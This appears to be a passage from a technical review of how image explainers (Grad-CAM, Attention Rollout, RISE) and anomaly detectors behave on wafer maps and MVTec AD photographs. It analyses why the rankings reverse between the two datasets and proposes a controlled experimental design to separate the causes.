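They started with D2Neighbors, a simple relative of KDE that scores an image by its pixel distances to the nearest training images. They kept the five categories where its F1 score was about 0.9 or higher: bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood. To find out which details raised the score, they rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and ran LRP on those patterns as well as on the pixels. The defects showed up mostly in patterns of medium fineness. The finest patterns raised the score at the border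 of the bottle, the printing on the capsule, specks on the pill, the wood grain and single bristles.

They therefore smoothed the test photographs before shrinking them, which removes the finest detail and improves the pictures. They had shrunk the training images with nearest-neighbour sampling, the crude method that Jia and colleagues used on their wafer maps.

| Detector | F1, same resizing | F1, smoother resizing | F1, smoother resizing, with blur layer |
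|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors missed 26% of the defective parts after the resizing was changed, up from 4%. Kauffmann and colleagues placed an 11 by 11 Gaussian blur layer in front of each detector before training. On wood with the original resizing, D2Neighbors had an F1 of 0.95 with the blur layer and 0.93 without it, so reducing the influence of the grain did not make this detector less accurate.

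The F1 scores need careful interpretation because 141 of the 167 pill test images are defective, so labelling every image defective gives an F1 of 0.92, the same as D2Neighbors and PatchCore scored. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the missed defects to lower scores for all images after smoothing. If so, a new threshold might recover some of those defects, and the fault would be milder than ranking good parts above defective ones. Nearly three quarters of PatchCore's average drop in F1 came from toothbrush, where its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64 on only 42 test images. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles so much that PatchCore's features no longer captured them.

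MVTec AD 2 allows a similar test because MVTec varied the lighting of the test images. Liang and Osorio Rivera compared INP-Former's scores under each lighting condition with its scores under regular lighting. In one condition, the version with six prototypes lost only 1.7 points of image AUROC but 9.3 points of AUPRO at the 5% limit, so it still ranked the images almost as well, but its maps were much worse at locating the defects. The version with one prototype lost 5.1 points of image AUROC and 4.3 points of AUPRO. The individual differences are noisy because each product had only 4 to 12 good images per lighting condition and the comparison used one training run.

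## Repeating the wafer-map comparison on MVTec AD

Jia and colleagues ran their four networks and explainers on MVTec AD to find out where the wafer-map results stop applying. The ranking changed, but much besides the images differed between the two experiments, so they call this part of the study exploratory and do not claim to know what caused the change.

### How the two experiments differ

| | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
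|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Labels | Nine classes | Good or defective |
| Image size | 64 by 64, one channel | 256 by 256, three colour channels |
| Grid behind a Grad-CAM heatmap | 2 by 2 | 8 by 8 |
| Training runs per network | Three | One |
| Images for testing heatmaps | 198 per run, 22 from each class | 200, all defective |
| Fill | Zero, with blur as an extra test | Zero |

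The networks had to start from pretrained weights because 3,748 photographs are too few to train a transformer from scratch. When Jia and colleagues tried to train ViT-Tiny that way, its balanced accuracy was only 55%, close to the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. They instead used the weights of DeiT-Tiny, a version of the same design trained on ImageNet with a method meant to need less data.

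Every photograph in the heatmap test shows a defective part, so the deletion test mostly measures how many pixels must be deleted before a network stops classifying the part as defective. If the network had originally classified the part as good, the test instead tracks its confidence in "good".

### Results

In the table, "own" means Grad-CAM for the first three networks and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny.

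| Network | Balanced accuracy | Deletion AUC, own | Insertion AUC, own | IoU, own | Deletion AUC, RISE | Insertion AUC, RISE | IoU, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.919 | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.937 | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.944 | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.872 | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |

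ViT-Tiny with Rollout had the best deletion AUC on the wafer maps but has the worst on MVTec AD. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM rose from third place to first, DenseNet121 moved from fourth to third, and Swin-Tiny stayed second. The models rank differently by insertion, with DenseNet121 first and ResNet18 last.

With RISE, all four networks had a deletion AUC of about 0.1 on the wafer maps, but on MVTec AD their scores range from 0.656 to 0.938. Grad-CAM beats RISE on deletion for all three networks with a shrinking grid, while Rollout loses to RISE on ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that explanations of Swin-Tiny behave like those of a convolutional network. The insertion scores complicate that interpretation because they reverse the ranking for three of the four networks. RISE has a higher insertion AUC than Grad-CAM on ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny, and a lower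 one than Rollout on ViT-Tiny.

ViT-Tiny with Rollout also has the highest IoU, 0.244, despite its poor deletion AUC. Jia and colleagues suggest that its attention spreads over the defect without ranking the pixels that the network relies on. In every network, the one of the two explainers with the better deletion AUC has the lower IoU. Four networks is a small sample, but the table gives no evidence that heatmaps that match the mask better are also more faithful.

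Part of the reason may be that heatmaps tend to highlight whatever stands out in an image. *Feature salience* (2026) tested explainers on images with added watermarks and found that whether the watermark was linked to the label during training explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance the explainers gave it. If Rollout behaves similarly, it could highlight a dark scratch on pale wood even when ViT-Tiny bases its answer on something else.

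### Estimating the missing random baseline

Jia and colleagues report random-order scores for the wafer maps but not for MVTec AD, so it is hard to tell whether a deletion AUC of 0.770 is merely poor or no better than random order. The random-order baseline can differ a great deal between set-ups, as Poolpol and colleagues showed in their breast MRI study.

The published scores still allow a rough check. Deleting a random 30% of an image's pixels leaves a random 70% on a blank background. An insertion test in random order produces the same kind of image when it has restored 70%. On average, the two curves therefore pass through the same confidences in opposite directions, so insertion AUC minus deletion AUC is zero for a random order, whatever the network and the fill. The wafer-map baselines support this, since the two random-order scores never differed by more than 0.022.

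On MVTec AD the differences are:

| Network | Own explainer | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MVTec AD, Grad-CAM did clearly better than chance on all three of its networks, whereas on the wafer maps its difference from chance was between −0.04 and 0.05. Rollout fell from 0.47 on the wafer maps to 0.09. The ranking therefore changed both because Grad-CAM began to work and because Rollout almost stopped working. RISE was far better than chance on every network on the wafer maps, but on MVTec AD it did no better than a random order on ResNet18 and DenseNet121. A good explanation of the reversal has to account for all three changes.

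The size of the difference still depends on the fill, as Picard and colleagues found. Only a difference of zero means the same thing on both datasets, so the 0.43 here cannot be compared directly with the 0.47 on the wafer maps.

### Finer masks and fewer layers

The 32-pixel cells of RISE's usual 8 by 8 grid may be too coarse for small defects. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the test with finer grids, using 50 images instead of 200. The table gives the deletion AUC.

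| RISE grid | ResNet18 with CBAM | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 0.886 | 0.709 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 16 by 16 | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| 32 by 32 | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.914 |

Finer grids mostly made RISE worse, and Jia and colleagues conclude that coarse masks do not explain its poor results. They did not vary the number of masks, the fill or the smoothing. The number of masks could matter, because a fine grid rarely hides a whole defect. If a defect spans four cells and each cell stays visible half the time, only one mask in 16 hides all of it, which gives RISE less contrast to measure.

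On ViT-Tiny, the RISE result went from 0.656 to 0.989. RISE therefore beats Rollout (0.770) on this network only with the coarsest grid. Part of the increase may also come from the switch to a smaller set of images, and running all three grids on the same 50 images would show how much.

Another test on ViT-Tiny used only the class token's attention in the last layer and gave a deletion AUC of 0.857, so combining all 12 layers in Rollout helped on MVTec AD as it had on the wafer maps. Jia and colleagues infer that the depth of Rollout is not the main problem and that the pretrained attention matrices only partly match the decision ViT-Tiny learned during fine-tuning.

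### Details that remain unclear

Jia and colleagues list the threshold for IoU as the 50th percentile, which would normally mark half the pixels in every image. Defects cover on average about 3.7% of a defective image in MVTec AD, so the mean IoU would then be at most about 0.07. Grad-CAM can exceed this limit because it sets negative values to zero, and if more than half the pixels are zero, fewer than half lie above the median. Rollout and RISE give almost every pixel a positive value, yet their IoUs range from 0.116 to 0.244, above the limit.

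They must therefore have used some other rule, perhaps a threshold at half of each heatmap's highest value. Under that rule, a more diffuse heatmap marks a larger area. Rollout's lead could then come from how concentrated its heatmaps are, rather than from locating defects more accurately. Jia and colleagues say their code is public, so the evaluation script should show which rule they used.

The number of images is a smaller problem. If the 11 or so images beyond the expected 189 came from the training set, they could shift an average by at most 0.055, which is less than the gap between any two neighbouring networks in the deletion ranking. The problem would be larger if all 200 were drawn from the whole dataset, because the networks would have trained on about 70% of them.

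Nobody knows how much the scores would vary with retraining. On the wafer maps, one design's average deletion AUC varied by up to 0.035 between runs. The gaps on MVTec AD are at least 0.096, but runs may differ more on this dataset because it has only about 880 defective training images.

### Weighing the possible causes

Of the possible causes, Jia and colleagues stress pretraining most. They argue that networks trained from scratch on wafer maps end up with similar internal representations, so differences in faithfulness come mainly from the explainers. Pretrained networks start with different features learned from ImageNet, and those differences then dominate. This could explain why RISE's scores differ so much between networks, but not why RISE does no better than a random order on two of them. A network with unusual features still relies on some pixels, and RISE should be able to find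 them.

They also suggest that ImageNet features suit the texture-like defects in MVTec AD better in networks with a shrinking grid than in ViT-Tiny. If so, Grad-CAM's advantage should be large for leather and carpet and small for a transistor with a missing lead. They report no results by category, so this can't be tested with their data.

Using two labels instead of nine should raise the deletion AUC of all four networks, and it would change their order only if they respond differently to missing evidence. ResNet18's average of 0.413 is below 0.5, the confidence of a network that finds both labels equally likely, so it must have switched to "good" on many images after the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest were removed.

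ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy is unlikely to be the main cause. It was also the least accurate classifier on the wafer maps, where it had the best deletion AUC, and Jia and colleagues treat accuracy as an accompanying factor. The accuracy figures imply that ViT-Tiny found about 79% of the defective parts, ResNet18 85%, and Swin-Tiny and DenseNet121 89%. Even if every missed part had a deletion AUC of 1, the worst possible, excluding those parts would not change the ranking. The deletion AUCs would be 0.31 for ResNet18, 0.45 for Swin-Tiny, 0.63 for DenseNet121 and 0.71 for ViT-Tiny.

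**Grid size** fits the results better. Grad-CAM's grid had four values on a wafer map and 64 on a photograph, and its scores rose from chance level to well above it. But a finer grid for Grad-CAM can't explain why Rollout got worse.

Changing only the fill can reorder the networks. When Jia and colleagues replaced zero fill with blur on the wafer maps, ResNet18 moved to first place and ViT-Tiny dropped to third, which resembles the result on MVTec AD. They used only zero fill on the photographs, although they note that blurred or average-coloured fills are more common for natural images.

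### Blank patches that look like defects

On this dataset, the networks could mistake zero-filled patches for damage, because a blank patch on leather, for example, can look like a hole or a stain. They trained on rotated, flipped and noisy images, which does not teach them that a blank square in the middle of a part is harmless. If they make this mistake, their confidence in "defective" stays high even when the real defect is gone.

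This is an inference from the published scores and not a measured result, but three observations support it.

The deletion and insertion scores are both high. When the deletion test has removed the top 30% of pixels, the network receives the other 70%, and when the insertion test has restored the top 30%, it receives only those, so each pixel is visible in exactly one of the two images. A typical defect covers less than 4% of the photograph, so in most such pairs one image contains nearly all of the defect. If the network were certain with the defect in view and undecided, at 0.5, without it, the average of the two AUCs would be about 0.75. If it switched to "good" without the defect, the average would be about 0.5. For DenseNet121 with RISE, the average is 0.94. On the wafer maps, the averages for all networks and explainers lay between 0.45 and 0.52.

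Missed defects can't explain much of the 0.94, because DenseNet121 missed only about one in ten. Parts with several defects could explain more, since each image in a pair may contain enough damage to justify the answer.

ViT-Tiny also seems to have classified an entirely blank image as defective. Its deletion AUC with 16 by 16 masks was 0.989. If Jia and colleagues used 20 equal steps and the usual trapezoidal rule, the blank image at the end counts for one fortieth of the area. A confidence of 0.5 on that image would limit the AUC to 0.9875, even if the network had been completely certain until then. In that case, the average confidence in the original answer must have stayed above 0.5 with no pixels left. That answer was presumably "defective" for most of these 50 images. The AUC is only slightly above 0.9875, but the result is in the expected direction.

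Blank patches would also explain why RISE failed, because its masks blank out about half of every image. In the earlier chipped-tile example, a pixel on the chip scored 0.90 and a pixel elsewhere 0.55, because the network's confidence fell to 20% when a mask hid the chip. If the blank areas kept the confidence at 88% when the chip was hidden, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.89. Each score is an average over roughly 2,000 masks, so if the confidence varied by 0.2 from mask to mask, chance alone would move each score by about 0.004. One or two of the 64 cells could then match the chip by luck.

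There is also evidence against the idea. ResNet18 often switched to "good" when the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM were removed, so it does not always classify large blank areas as damage. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking the defect in photographs of metal castings greatly lowered its classifier's confidence. The effect may depend on the shape of the blank area, since one large hole has fewer edges than many small ones.

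Good images offer a direct test:

1. Take the good test images that a network accepts. There are about 600, and the four networks wrongly reject only between 1% and 4% of good images.
2. Pair each one with a defective image of the same product, and blank out the same pixels that the deletion test removed from the defective image at each step.
3. Count how often the network now answers "defective".
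4. Repeat the test with other fills, including the matching area from another good photograph, as Lee used to replace defects.

If blank patches look like defects to the networks, the share of rejected images should rise steeply when patches are filled with zeros and stay near 1% to 4% when they are filled with material from a good photograph. One could then retrain the networks with random blank patches on both good and defective images, so that a blank patch no longer predicts the label. If RISE then gave similar scores for all four networks, the zero fill would explain why its scores differed before.

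### What other comparisons found

Changing only the network can change how explainers rank. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explainers on eight pretrained networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ranked the explainers on each network by how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Grad-CAM ranked first on a ResNet-50 and last on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. The networks also differed in size, from about 9 to 88 million weights, so design alone may not explain the changes in ranking.

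Its results also show how much a lenient localisation score can miss. On Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box for every image, but only 51% of the heatmap's total lay on the object. Rollout on a standard vision transformer hit the box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout did much worse here than on MVTec AD, where it had the top IoU, though finding an animal that fills much of a photograph is a different task from finding a scratch.

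The closest match to the MVTec AD experiment is Zabulis's (2024) master's thesis, *Analysis of Defect Localization in Images Employing Explainability Methods*. Zabulis fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks to separate defective from defect-free images of circuit boards and gears, then localised the defects with class activation mapping, a close relative of Grad-CAM, for the convolutional networks and Rollout for the small vision transformers. Both kinds of network had nearly the same accuracy, which removes one of the complications in the study by Jia and colleagues. The best IoU on circuit boards was 0.47 for a convolutional network and 0.35 for a transformer. On gears it was 0.15 and 0.13.

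The convolutional networks did best on both of the other datasets, but the transformer had the best IoU on MVTec AD. Zabulis notes that the circuit-board masks are rough and include a lot of undamaged background, which may penalise the transformers' more precise heatmaps.

Zabulis also tested grid size on its own by leaving out a late stage of the convolutional networks, which refined the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14:

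| Network | IoU on circuit boards, coarse grid | IoU on circuit boards, fine grid | IoU on gears, coarse grid | IoU on gears, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The finer grid helped on circuit boards and hurt on gears, with almost no change in accuracy. The best way to combine attention heads in Rollout also depended on the dataset. Taking the maximum worked best on circuit boards, while the mean or minimum worked better on gears. A setting tuned on one dataset can therefore be wrong for the other.

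Some comparisons report stable results. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers satellite and aerial images, found that Grad-CAM had the best localisation scores on all its datasets, with one exception, and that scores varied little between datasets. *Playing the network backward* (2026) moved an explainer from ImageNet to Pascal VOC, another set of everyday photographs, without changing its settings. The explainer still led on one localisation score (0.459 against 0.413 for the runner-up), even though the researchers had retuned every competitor for the new images. Other methods led on faithfulness. Within each study the datasets are of the same general kind, so they differ less than wafer maps and photographs do.

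Other reports of consistency use weaker tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, four explainers beat the baseline on deletion and insertion for every network. Explainers can do this even if their ranking changes between networks. Ahangar and colleagues found that heatmaps agreed with physical defects for both a casting classifier and a detector of flaws in metal surfaces, but they judged the agreement mainly by eye and gave no deletion or insertion scores. Such a comparison would probably have missed the reversal on MVTec AD.

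Poolpol and colleagues found a more useful kind of stability. They used the same network and images throughout and changed only how they removed patches, using black, white, the darkest value in the image and attention masking. Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted version of Rollout were the best two explainers every time, although they swapped places and, with black patches, barely beat a random order.

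### A comparison that could separate the causes

To separate the causes, one would change one factor at a time in both the wafer-map and MVTec AD experiments. With the wafer-map experiment alone, one would miss any factor that matters only for photographs.

| Factor | Change to the wafer-map experiment | Change to the MVTec AD experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Start from the ImageNet weights | Start from a second set of pretrained weights for each design |
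| Labels | Use "pattern" and "none" only | Group the 73 defect types into a few kinds, such as hole, scratch and missing part |
| Grid size | Enlarge the maps to 256 by 256, copying each cell | Leave out the last stage of the networks with a shrinking grid |
| Fill | Replace failed dies with working ones; also blur | Use matching material from a good photograph; also average colour and blur |
| Blank patches | None needed | Retrain with random blank patches on good and defective images |
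| Accuracy | Score only the maps that all four networks classify correctly | Score only the photographs that all four networks classify correctly |
| Kind of defect | Report each pattern separately | Report each category separately |

Enlarging the wafer maps is the most informative change. It adds no detail about the wafer, but it gives Grad-CAM an 8 by 8 grid, the same as on the photographs. If ViT-Tiny uses patches of 16 pixels, Rollout keeps its 16 by 16 grid. If Grad-CAM does clearly better than a random order on the enlarged maps, the coarse grid was limiting it on the original ones. If it stays at chance, something other than the finer grid explains its improvement on MVTec AD.

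The comparison should also include replacing failed dies with working ones, because this removes a failure pattern without leaving a hole in the wafer map. It corresponds to replacing a crack with intact material, so the fills in the two experiments would be nearly equivalent.

Each network should have the same set of explainers, as far as its design allows. Grad-CAM, RISE, a random order and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image can be used with every network, while Rollout suits only ViT-Tiny. On ViT-Tiny, Nishankar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the input of the last transformer block because the patch tokens that leave that block receive no gradient. This supports the suspicion that the blank Grad-CAM heatmap for ViT-Tiny on a wafer map was an artefact of the chosen layer. Grad-CAM also has no standard version for vision transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026)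 examines 13 methods in detail and finds several distinct ways of adapting the technique, so a study has to state which one it uses.

Training each network five times would be much safer than training it once. If the four networks were equally good, there would still be a 6% chance of the same one coming first in three runs out of three, but only a 0.4% chance in five out of five. On MVTec AD, each run could hold out a different fifth of the images, so that each of the 1,258 defective photographs would serve as a test image once. This gives an average of 84 per category. A sample of 200 would give only about 13 per category, too few to tell whether Grad-CAM does better on leather than on transistors. The share of defective images differs between products, which would still give the networks a small cue, so the results by category should compare good and defective images of the same product.

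*Learn to Rank* (2026) is a useful example for scoring because it reports every explainer on one vision transformer under black, average-coloured and blurred fills side by side. The deletion and insertion scores need a random-order baseline for each fill. For localisation, average precision avoids the choice of threshold, and IoU is easy to interpret if every heatmap marks the same stated share of the image.

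The full design takes about 175 training runs, while Jia and colleagues needed 16. But much of it requires no new training, because the random order, the extra fills, the masked good images and the scores by category could all use the four networks they have already fine-tuned on MVTec AD.
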